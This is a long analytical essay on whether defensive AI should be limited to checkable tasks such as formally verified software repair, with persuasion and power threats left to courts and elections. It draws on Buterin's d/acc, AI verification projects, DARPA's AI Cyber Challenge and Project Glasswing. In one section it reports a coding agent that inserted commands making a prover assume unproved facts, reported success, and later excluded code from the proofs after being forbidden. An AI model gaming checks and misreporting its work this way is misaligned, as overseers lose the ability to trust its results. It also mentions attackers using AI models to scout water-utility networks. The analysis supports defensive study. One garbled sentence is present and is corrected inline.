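# Dividing Defence Against AI-Driven Attacks: Checkable Tasks for AI, Persuasion and Power for Human Institutions

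## The proposed division of labour and the argument for it

AI systems can now find flaws in software, break into computers and hold persuasive conversations with very large numbers of people. Defenders can use the same abilities, so a society has to decide how much of its defence to hand to AI. One strategy gives defensive AI only tasks where people can define success exactly and a checking procedure can confirm it, such as repairing software flaws and proving programs correct. It leaves threats that involve questions about what people ought to believe, or who ought to rule, to courts, elections and journalism.

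### Two attacks on one town

Suppose two attacks hit the same town in the same month. In the first, intruders use an AI system to find a flaw in the water utility's software that lets them send commands to pumps and valves without logging in.

Real intruders have come close to this. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes a campaign in 2025 and 2026 against Mexican government bodies, including Monterrey's water utility. According to the security firm Dragos, an unidentified attacker used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI to scout the networks and write attack tools. One model identified a gateway to the utility's control equipment as a likely target, but the attempt to reach that equipment failed. In the United States, hackers tried to break into at least 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026, according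 to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems*. They targeted the small computers that run pumps and valves, and staff had to operate the equipment by hand. Several other states reported similar attacks, and some utilities told residents to boil their water (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*).

The town's engineers can write down what a successful repair would be. The controller must not carry out any command from a sender who has not logged in, and it must carry out every command from logged-in staff as it did before. This is a *specification*, an exact statement of what counts as success at a task. A *checker* is a procedure that decides whether a result meets its specification. In this case, the checker might replay the attack against the repaired software and then run the utility's old tests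 to confirm that the pumps still respond. A stricter checker would verify a formal proof that no input can bypass the login. The mayor, her rival and the intruder would all agree on whether the repair passed. *Formally specifiable defence* is defensive work whose success people can specify and check without deciding what anyone should value.

The engineers can start the repair without knowing who the attacker was. In the Minnesota case, suspicion first fell on hackers aligned with Iran, but the US government had not attributed the attack to anyone when Homeland Security News Wire published its account.

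In the second attack, chatbots text the town's voters a few weeks before an election. They tailor each conversation to the voter, so a parent hears about the school's drinking fountains and a pensioner about water bills. They keep saying that the mayor ignored warnings about the utility. Some of what they tell people is false, much is true but selective, and the rest is opinion. The town wants a specification for stopping the manipulation while leaving honest campaigning alone.

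It could try a rule against automated persuasion, but that might also catch the mayor's own side, because American campaigns already use AI bots to hold personalised text conversations with thousands of potential voters (Prior, 2026, *AI Bots Are Impersonating Political Candidates In Midterm Text Message Campaigns*). A rule against false statements would miss the selective truths and punish honest mistakes.

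A rule against concealment looks more promising. Shortly before the midterm elections of November 2026, NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reported that ChatGPT was citing political advertising made to look like local journalism. One such site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about one candidate for Congress. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that campaigns would naturally tailor their message to chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet crosses into deception. Many people will agree with her, but this is an ethical judgement about how openly people must speak in politics. It doesn't clearly apply to a worker at the water plant who posts about the mayor's negligence under a false name, though she is also hiding who she is.

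Software can measure some signs of coordination. UA.NEWS's *2026 U.S. Elections* reports that the monitoring company Cyabra looked for simultaneous posts and repeated talking points in six midterm races and classified about 19,300 accounts as fake or coordinated. A vice-president of the company added that real users automate their accounts too, and that real people run some of the fake profiles by hand. A count of coordinated posts is checkable, but it doesn't show whether the coordination is a fraud on the voters or a movement with a good organiser.

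The mayor's case is a *persuasion threat*, the use of AI to change what people believe or want in ways they would reject if they understood them. That last condition depends on *idealised deliberation*, meaning the reasoning a person or community would do with enough time, information and freedom from manipulation. Nobody can run that reasoning overnight and compare the output, as the engineers can with their pumps. A *power threat* is the use of AI to gain or keep control over others without rightful authority or effective checks. The town would face a power threat if the mayor lost the vote and used an AI surveillance system to stay in office. Both are *value-laden threats*, because telling them from legitimate activity requires a judgement about what is good, fair or rightful.

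### The six premises

The case for dividing the work in this way rests on six claims.

1. For some defensive tasks, people can specify success and check it without making value judgements.
2. AI that works only on those tasks gives real protection.
3. Nobody can specify defence against persuasion and power threats in the same way.
4. Human institutions are the rightful judges of those threats.
5. The institutions can act in time.
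6. Society can keep the two halves of the work apart.

Premises 1 and 3 are about concepts, and a good counterexample could refute either. If someone wrote a definition of manipulation that a machine could apply and rival parties accepted, premise 3 would be false and much of the reason for limiting AI's role would no longer hold. Premises 2, 5 and 6 depend on how software, institutions and attackers behave in practice. Premise 4 is a moral claim, which evidence can bear on but not settle.

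Premise 5 needs three more terms. *Latency* is the time from the start of an attack to an effective institutional response. *Throughput* is the number of cases an institution can handle properly in a given time. An institution is *keeping pace* if it responds before harm becomes irreversible and has enough throughput to keep its backlog from growing without limit. A court could meet only the first condition, for instance by ruling on the mayor's complaint in time while a thousand similar complaints pile up.

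If premise 5 failed, the first four could still hold, but the strategy would fail. The town's pumps would be secure, but the court would rule on the chatbots six months after the vote. Premise 6 could fail in a less obvious way. Suppose the intruders give up on the pumps and send residents a forged notice that the water is poisoned. People could end up fighting over bottled water even though the checker has confirmed that the software is secure. Whether they believe the utility's denial depends on how much they trust the utility, and repairing the controllers won't change that.

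### Where the pieces come from

The argument combines ideas from different sources. Its central distinction goes back to the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum. Buterin proposed *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, and preferring those that do not require a powerful central authority. The "d" also stands for decentralisation, democracy and differential. His reason is partly political, since he argues that free forms of government are more likely to survive where defence is easy, as in Switzerland, which is protected by its mountains.

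Buterin divides defensive technology into the physical and the digital. Physical defence includes large-scale technology, such as infrastructure that survives a war, and small-scale technology, such as protection against disease. He divides digital defence by how hard it is "to agree, in principle, who the attacker is", using "cyber defence" for the easy cases and "info-defence" for the harder ones. Cyber defence covers attacks such as hacking into a wallet or flooding a website with traffic to knock it offline, while the main example for info-defence is misinformation. He places scams in between, because judging them is more subjective than telling a hacker from an ordinary user but less subjective than settling disputes over controversial events.

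The six-premise strategy turns this gradient into a boundary. It also replaces Buterin's test, whether people agree about who the attacker is, with whether they can specify success (premise 1). The two tests usually give the same result, but not always. For example, engineers could prove that nobody can open a certain phone without its passcode, and a machine could check the proof, even in a country bitterly divided over whether the police should be able to open it. This work would belong to AI under premise 1, but it is less clear that it would count as cyber defence under Buterin's test.

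Buterin gives AI and other new technology a role in the contested half. For info-defence he recommends Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that attaches corrections to posts when users from across the political spectrum approve them. He also recommends prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and suggests that AIs could trade in them to make up for low activity. He calls info-defence "inherently more collective" than cyber defence, and so proposes better collective tools. His January revision, *d/acc* (2025), goes further. It describes a scheme for funding public projects in which a jury answers a small random sample of questions about what each project is worth, and competing AI models fill in the rest. AI would then be extending human judgements of value, a task it would not be given under the strategy.

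The revision keeps the same domains. Buterin asks how an AI might take over the world, and pairs hacking with cyber defence, an engineered plague with biological defence, and persuasion with info-defence. He does not repeat the 2023 essay's test of whether people can agree on who the attacker is.

Buterin's views on premises 1 and 2 are close to the strategy and have moved closer. Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* reports his view that AI-assisted formal verification will advance computer security. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reports that in September 2026 he called cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring", provided that the industry changes how it builds software. He argued that if AI can prove famous theorems, it can prove that a program is secure. He also warned that a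 definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still leave out something important, which bears directly on premise 1.

He is less sure that there will be enough time. The criticism of his first essay that he found most compelling was that strong AI might arrive within a few years, before anyone had built the defences he recommended. In *d/acc*, he responded by considering legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a temporary cut in the world's computing power. The worry is about how fast people can build technology, but it applies at least as much to how fast courts and legislatures can act.

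### Who may judge: the case for premise 4

Premise 4, the argument from legitimacy, concerns who has the right to decide rather than who would decide most accurately. Someone has to rule on whether the chatbot campaign against the mayor was foul play, and the ruling will help one side in a contest for power. People can accept a ruling against their own side when it comes from a body whose authority they helped create, such as a court applying laws that their representatives passed. A company that trained a language model in another country has no such authority in the town.

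The argument from accountability is that people who make decisions should have to answer for them. A judge publishes reasons, and a higher court can overturn the ruling. Buterin cites the board of OpenAI, which tried to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, as an example of the opposite. He writes that five people made key decisions on secret information and refused to explain themselves until employees threatened to quit en masse. An AI system that ruled on manipulation would put whoever trains and configures it in much the same position as that board. The system could give reasons on request, but the town could not be sure that those reasons had produced the ruling.

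The argument from the correction of errors seems to me-free observers the most persuasive of the three, because it follows from premise 3.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "The argument from the correction of errors is the most persuasive of the three, because it follows from premise 3."]

If an AI botches the repair of the pump software, the checker rejects it the same night. No checker can do this for a wrong ruling about manipulation, because there is no specification to test the ruling against. The mistake is found and corrected only if the people it hurts can object and somebody has the power to reverse it. Appeals, repeated elections and rival newspapers make this possible, though slowly and clumsily. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) counts voting, civil rights and suffrage among the biggest advances in civilisation, and stresses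 that they were social ideas and not technologies. The extension of the vote was also a correction, which institutions made under pressure from people they had excluded.

Another reason to rely on human institutions against power threats is that the people in them can refuse to cooperate. Buterin credits humans in the chain of command with preventing nuclear wars and allowing the opening of the Berlin Wall, and fears that robot armies would remove this check. Nielsen adds that even dictators have needed some political legitimacy to start and sustain wars, and that this need may go away. Clerks, judges and election workers can act as a similar check, since a mayor who wants to ignore a lost election needs many of them to go along with her.

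Nobody could test a model's prediction of what the town would conclude after idealised deliberation without holding something close to that deliberation. This is a reply to a possible defence of AI judgement, that a good enough model could make the deliberation unnecessary by predicting its conclusion. Premise 4 still allows a judge to use AI to sort filings or find precedents, so long as the judge makes the decision.

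The serious reply is that institutions can be captured or partisan. If the town's judge owes his post to the mayor, her rival owns the local paper, and the election office reports to her, then calling these bodies the rightful judges of the chatbot campaign is unconvincing. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Buterin gave the example of Russia, where the authorities let a protest happen, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and knock on their doors days or months later. In such a country the state is the power threat. *d/acc* warns more generally that "the center is often itself the source of risk", and cites the World Health Organization's years of failure to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

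How convincing this reply seems depends partly on where a person has lived. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, attributed his readiness to trust authorities to growing up in Australia in the 1990s and 2000s, and Buterin answered that he came from "Mother Russia". Buterin also described an American culture war in which each side suspects the other of plotting to end democracy. In a town divided like that, half the voters may dismiss any ruling about the mayor as partisan, however careful the court has been.

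The reply refutes premise 4 as an unconditional claim, since being a court is not enough to make a court a rightful judge. It gives much less support to AI judges, because a government that had captured the courts would also choose the model and write its instructions, and would find one system easier to control than several hundred officials. Buterin's preferred alternative, spreading judgement among the public, also has limits. Community Notes cannot order a recount, and it works only where opposing camps can agree, which excludes the accusations that divide a town most deeply.

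Buterin's experience with Gitcoin Grants, a crowdfunding scheme for public goods, also led him close to an argument for courts. He once proposed letting people pay to reduce the money a project received, and many participants hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised ways of dealing with harm are very hard to design, that mob justice is the standard example of how they go wrong, and that even highly democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board.

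Premise 4 is defensible, then, if institutions count as the rightful judges only while losers can appeal, voters can replace the people in charge, and other institutions are free to contradict them. Where no institution meets these conditions, a power threat has already succeeded and there is no rightful judge under the premise. Defensive AI would still keep repairing software, including the unchecked government's.

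## Defensive tasks whose success can be checked

The repair of the town's water controller looks like a clear case of the checkable work that premise 1 describes. Suppose the controller receives messages over the network and copies each one into a *buffer*, a stretch of memory with room for 64 bytes. (A byte holds roughly one character of text.)

The flaw is that the program copies the whole message without checking that it fits in the buffer. An 80-byte message fills the buffer and spills its last 16 bytes into the neighbouring memory, where the program might keep its record of who has logged in. An attacker who chooses those 16 bytes carefully can change the record. *Cyber Defence*, Metz's New York Times article about companies that build AI to verify software, describes the same kind of overflow as a way for attackers to get in.

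The engineers can write the specification in two parts. A *precondition* must be true before the copying starts, and a *postcondition* must be true when it ends. Let n be the length of the message in bytes.

- Precondition: the message really contains n bytes, the buffer really has room for 64, and the two do not overlap in memory.
- Postcondition: if n is at most 64, the first n bytes of the buffer match the message, no other memory has changed, and the program reports success. If n is more than 64, no memory has changed and the program reports an error.

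The repair is one comparison, which makes the program refuse any message longer than 64 bytes.

### Review, tests and proof

The engineers could ask experienced programmers to read the repaired code. Expert reviewers are good at raising questions that nobody wrote down, such as whether the controller should refuse a long message in an emergency, but they also miss things. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), by the creator of the programming language and proof checker Lean, gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the private communications of millions of users and survived two years of code review. Heartbleed closely resembled the controller's flaw. The software relied on the length stated in a message and sent back whatever lay in memory past the message's real end. In the terms used above, the first part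 of the precondition was false and no code checked it.

Tests run the program on sample inputs. The engineers might send messages of 10, 63, 64, 65 and 5,000 bytes. Suppose an AI wrote the repair and made a subtle mistake. Before the comparison, its code stores the length in a variable that restarts from zero after 65,535. For a message of 65,546 bytes, the variable holds 10, so the comparison succeeds and the program copies all 65,546 bytes into a space for 64. The code still passes every test that uses a message shorter than 65,536 bytes. An engineer who knows this kind of mistake would test for it, but no set of tests can cover every message, since there are 2^512 possible 64-byte messages alone.

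A machine-checked proof covers all of those messages at once. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, and for the correct repair the proof is short. Once the comparison has succeeded, n is at most 64. The proof then shows that after the program has copied k bytes, the first k bytes of the buffer match the message and nothing else has changed. This is true when k is zero. It remains true after each further byte, because that byte goes into position k, which is less than n and therefore inside the buffer. When k reaches n, this statement is the postcondition.

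The faulty repair fails at the first step. Its comparison shows only that n leaves a remainder of at most 64 when divided by 65,536, which doesn't imply that n itself is at most 64. The engineers would find the mistake even if nobody had thought to send such a long message.

### Accepting work from an AI that nobody trusts

A proof checker applies the same rules of logic whoever wrote the proof, so engineers do not need to know how an AI found a repair or whether the AI's developer is honest. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls this approach "vericoding". A person writes the specification, an AI writes both the program and the proof, and a small checker tests whether the proof is valid.

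Mathematicians already depend on this arrangement. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model, in about 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, no human could read all the lines, but Lean's developers ran the code through the checker and said they had full confidence in the proof.

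This arrangement fails if the AI can change what the prover checks. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a programming language built for proof. When one agent could not prove parts of an encryption program, it inserted commands that made the prover assume the missing facts, and then reported success. Philipp caught this in review and forbade it, but the agent later excluded many pieces of code from the proof. An agent working on the water controller could also cheat by making the prover assume that no message is longer than 64 bytes. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for verified software, guards against such cheating by copying only the agents' permitted edits into a fresh version of each project and rejecting proofs that rely on unapproved assumptions.

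Even with an honest proof, the engineers have to trust the checker. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of a bug in its core. The developers pushed a fix an hour after they received a report on 28 July, according to the account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Running a second, independently written checker helps but isn't a complete defence. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) explains that the checker nanoda did not have this bug, but that Kumar showed one proof could exploit both the Lean bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

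Some proofs also depend on much more than the checker's small core. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function in Lean that gave one answer under its logical definition and another when compiled. The security firm used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. This required an option that lets a proof rely on the results of compiled code, which means trusting the compiler too. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, so a careful engineer would have noticed that this one relied on compiled code.

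The specification causes trouble more often, because a proof only shows that the program matches its specification. One of Philipp's agents swapped two fields in the formula for making encryption keys in SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers. Every proof still succeeded, because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The opening exchange appeared to work too, but the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

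The buffer example has the same problem on a smaller scale. A program that refuses every message never overflows, so a controller that refused every command from staff would satisfy a specification that only forbids overflows. The fuller postcondition above rules this out, but it still requires the controller to refuse a 70-byte command for an emergency shutdown. The people who run the pumps should decide whether the town wants that.

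Finally, a proof applies to a model of the machine and its surroundings. The buffer proof assumes that nothing else writes to that memory during the copying, and that the compiler and processor behave as described. Software beneath the verified code can still have flaws. In one experiment, an AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original for any input under a gigabyte. The blog kirancodes.me reports that more than 105 million automated test runs found no memory flaws in the verified code, but did find a buffer overflow in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting software on which every Lean program runs.

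Philipp tested separately for timing leaks, because a program can give all the right answers and still reveal a secret key by how long it takes to run.

### What AI could prove by late 2026

For a long time, formal verification took too much work to be used in ordinary software. The seL4 kernel, a small version of the part of an operating system that controls the hardware, had 8,700 lines of code as of 2009. Proving them correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

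Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a kernel of 6,657 lines that wasn't designed to be verified. The work took 102 days, including the time spent building their method. The proof runs to about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4, but length matters much less when a machine checks the proof. The two projects proved different things, so the figures do not measure how much faster AI has made the work.

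Kaashoek and Zeldovich reduced the number of things that must be trusted. Their proof is about the compiled program, so a compiler error cannot invalidate it. Their model of the machine includes several processor cores running at once, devices that write directly to memory, and power cuts. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor model they had taken from RISC-V International, the body behind the processor's design. The bug in the model shows that the description of the hardware can also be wrong.

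One of their theorems covers what appears on the screen. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a listed set of errors. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so the researchers ran xv6 to check that it responds. The proof also doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another. The researchers did much of the work themselves. They designed the overall approach and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

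Philipp's results suggest that AI-written proof is strongest at tasks like the town's buffer repair. For most of the encryption schemes and all of the communication protocols, his agents' proofs rule out overflows and similar errors but don't show that the software computes the right result. The software passed 49,280 separate proof checks. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the work on one encryption scheme, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable job, though he calls this single comparison illustrative only.

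Agents did worse on larger programs. Ye and colleagues asked agents to write 43 whole software projects and prove them correct, and in August 2026 the best agent completed 27. Every system they tried failed on the same ten projects, mostly where a property depended on many parts of the program working together. In May 2026 the company Logical Intelligence (2026) reported that its own agent scored 100% on Verina, a benchmark of individual functions. Specialised systems may not be necessary, since *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that a general coding agent wrote better proofs than purpose-built tools.

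Ye and colleagues also found that some of their own specifications were wrong, even after people had reviewed them. They discovered several errors by letting agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy. AI can therefore check specifications for contradictions, but this check won't catch a consistent specification that describes the wrong behaviour.

Proofs also need maintenance. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026), an executive at the software company AdaCore, describes a routine for copying data between buffers that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but a newer version of the prover could no longer complete the proof. Ochem expected the repair to take him several days and gave it to an AI agent.

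Buterin is optimistic about AI-assisted verification, but in a May 2026 post reported by Bankless he warned that proofs can miss critical assumptions and flaws in hardware or neighbouring systems, and that AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of insecure code. The bugs in Lean's runtime and the RISC-V model support the first warning. The second is consistent with premise 1, which requires only that some tasks be checkable, but so much insecure code could leave the town with a few verified programs among many unverified ones.

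### Extending proof to the physical and social world

A secure controller can still run the pumps badly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof from software to the effects of AI systems on the world, using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification, or puts a limit on the probability that it won't. For the town, the world model would describe pipes, pumps and demand, and the specification might require water pressure to stay above a certain level.

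Critics doubted that anyone could build good enough world models. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* used the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

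*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it errs on the side of caution. For example, scientists could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, without simulating a whole human body. They would reject the virus if any protein might help it enter, so the test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Similarly, the water utility could prove that pressure stays above a safe minimum without predicting its exact value.

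This answer works well for pumps but less well for people. Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot's replies will not spread misinformation. The model would have to cover everyone who might read or repeat them, and even a true statement or a real photograph can mislead when presented out of context. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* largely concedes the point. It recommends the approach for electrical grids and water supplies, but accepts that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. The advocates of guaranteed safety thus make a distinction similar to the one between the two attacks on the town.

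Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. If so, better models of the world would not be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipated this difficulty, since they wanted collective deliberation to determine which risks a specification allows. Their proposal therefore relies on a political process to supply the specification that the verifier checks against.

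### Checkable does not mean value-neutral

Engineers can also write exact specifications for systems that many people think nobody should build, and prove that the systems meet them. For example, a government could require that no message containing a phrase on its list ever reaches a subscriber, and an AI could write the filter and prove that it works. The filter might copy messages into a buffer with the same code as the water controller, and the same proof would apply to that code.

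*Beyond Defensive Technology* describes a dictator who uses AI models to monitor what people do online. Research that makes models harder to manipulate would also make the dictator's models harder for dissidents to subvert. The essay argues that defensive technology preserves the status quo, whether or not it is worth preserving.

Access control raises the same problem in a less extreme form. Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may see or do what in a computer system. According to de Moura, no new version ships unless its mathematical model, proofs and tests are up to date. Suppose the town's utility used Cedar to enforce a rule that lets the police see each household's hourly water use, which would show when people are at home. The software could apply the rule without error, and residents could still disagree about whether the police should have the data.

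Premise 1 still holds in these examples because it is about judging success, and everyone can agree that the filter blocks the listed phrases or that Cedar applies the police rule. But the premise is less useful for deciding what to hand to AI than it first appears. If defensive AI accepted every task with an exact specification, it would build the filter. Someone with the right to decide must also judge that the task is worth doing.

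This decision is easy for the buffer repair, since the mayor and her rival both want only the utility's staff to control the pumps. The same kind of repair is not neutral in every setting. Dissidents might need such an overflow to break into a device that spies on them, and fixing it would strengthen whoever controls the device. The town can treat its repair as uncontroversial because residents already accept that the utility should run the pumps.

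De Moura acknowledges that specifications for a voting system or a medical device contain value judgements, but argues that making them formal and public at least lets people see and audit those judgements, which is hard when they are buried in code. That would help the residents who object to the police rule, if the utility publishes it. But a proof that the censorship filter meets its specification would be just as valid if the government kept its list of phrases secret.

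## AI repair of software in practice

Suppose the overflow in the town's water controller comes from an open-source library, software that anyone may read and reuse, which the manufacturer built into the controller years ago. A correct repair to the library does not protect the town until the manufacturer adopts it and the utility installs it. Premise 2, the claim that AI working only on checkable tasks gives real protection, therefore depends on these steps as well as on the quality of the repair.

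### From a flaw to a protected pump

An AI system first finds a message that crashes the library. Someone then validates the finding by reproducing the crash and judging whether an attacker could use it. They disclose it privately to the library's *maintainers*, who are often volunteers. The maintainers write or accept a repair, called a *patch*, and release a new version. The manufacturer puts that version into an update for the controller, and the utility's engineers install the update when they can take the pumps out of service.

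| Step | What a checker can settle | What waits for people |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Whether an input makes the program fail | Very little |
| Validation | Whether the failure happens again | Whether it is a security flaw, and how serious |
| Disclosure | Almost nothing | Reaching the maintainers, who must read the report |
| Repair | Whether the attack still works and the old tests pass | Whether the program still does what its users need |
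| Release | Whether the new version builds and passes its tests | The decision to publish, and adoption by manufacturers |
| Installation | Which version a machine is running | Scheduling, trial runs and downtime |

Disclosure is slow partly by design, to give users time to update. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry's usual rule: whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. But if AI cuts the time to find a flaw from a month to an hour and a utility still installs updates once a year, the town it serves is hardly any safer.

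### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, which tested how well systems could find and repair software flaws with nearly all the human steps removed. Seven of the original 42 teams reached the final. Each entered a system that had to work for about 143 hours without human help, on a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, including the file-transfer tool curl (Zhang, Park et al., 2026, *SoK*). Most of the flaws imitated past mistakes.

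A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw, and up to six for a patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working. Late submissions earned less, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score.

Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, with 11 patched, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched.

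DARPA gave the average cost as about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be any successful submission, not just a repair, such as a proof that a flaw existed or a correct verdict on somebody else's report. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws (43 planted and 11 unplanted) that DARPA listed as patched, including all failed attempts. This is still cheap for a serious flaw, since companies sometimes pay outsiders hundreds of thousands of dollars just to report one.

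The quality of the patches is a bigger problem for premise 2. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI repair tools. Experts read the patches that had passed every automatic check and judged 20 of 53 from one tool and 26 of 57 from the other to be wrong. For the two top-scoring systems in the final, the error rates were about 16% and 21%. Some patches dealt with an endless loop by adding an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions. Another stopped an image program from crashing but made it show the wrong colours along the edges of pictures.

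The town's engineers could make the same mistake if they relied on replaying the attack and running old tests. A patch that cut every long message to 64 bytes would stop the overflow and pass the tests, as long as none of them included a long emergency command. The tools ran on models from 2025, so the error rates probably overstate how often current models fail. But better models don't fill gaps in the tests, so the fuller specifications and proofs in the previous section still matter.

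The result also depended heavily on ordinary engineering. One project, the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space, which Zhang and colleagues think probably disabled two systems that had been competitive until then. The winner scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because it kept running.

### Project Glasswing and the repair backlog

Outside a competition, maintainers have to read the flaw reports. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software. By 22 May the model had found 23,019 candidate issues in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and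 confirmed 1,587 as real flaws, including 1,094 as high or critical.

Repair was much slower. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

By November there were 37,966 findings. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, called the results "a staggering failure". Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September.

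Anthropic (2026) gives a different count on its disclosure dashboard, current to 2 November. It lists 5,087 findings that the company had reported to maintainers, who had since released patches for 629 of them, with or without a public notice.

| Count of repairs | Share of all 37,966 findings | Share of the 5,087 reported to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked fixed in the ledger | 0.6% | 4% |
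| 629 patched, according to the dashboard | 1.7% | 12% |

The share of reported findings that have been patched is the fairer measure of repair, because maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. The figure of 15 fixes since September is also misleading. In an earlier VulnCheck article, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) noted that the dashboard then listed 421 patched findings while the ledger listed 202. By the dashboard's count, maintainers released about 208 patches between the two articles.

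VulnCheck is still right about the backlog. Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings over the same period, or more than 50 for each new patch. At least 28,000 of the findings on the November dashboard had not been reviewed or received by anyone outside the company. Anthropic itself says human review is the bottleneck.

Two of VulnCheck's other criticisms concern quality. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings its partner firms reviewed were real, but its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. The rate therefore shows that the model seldom invents a flaw, not that each report is worth a maintainer's time. Garrity compared flaws for which both Claude's and the maintainers' ratings were public, and found that Claude had rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way.

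VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. The flaws may have been unimportant, or people may have repaired them in time, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

The ledger also leaves out repairs that partners made to their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. In a separate programme, companies used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually go through disclosure to volunteers. These repairs are the best evidence for premise 2, but the evidence is incomplete because Anthropic gave no total for how many flaws the partners had repaired, though they had found more than ten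 thousand serious ones by May. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected to this secrecy in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that the company "just says 'trust us'".

### What one project did with its reports

Curl's maintainers work in public, so outsiders can see how they handle the reports they receive. In the autumn they joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends a model's findings to maintainers without human review. On 5 November it sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities. VulnCheck examined the first 34 that the project published. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, had confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine.

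Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has since published verdicts on all 45 reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. He judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs. The remaining report was so wrong that its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. Few of the rejected reports were therefore invented, since 41 of the 45 identified a real defect.

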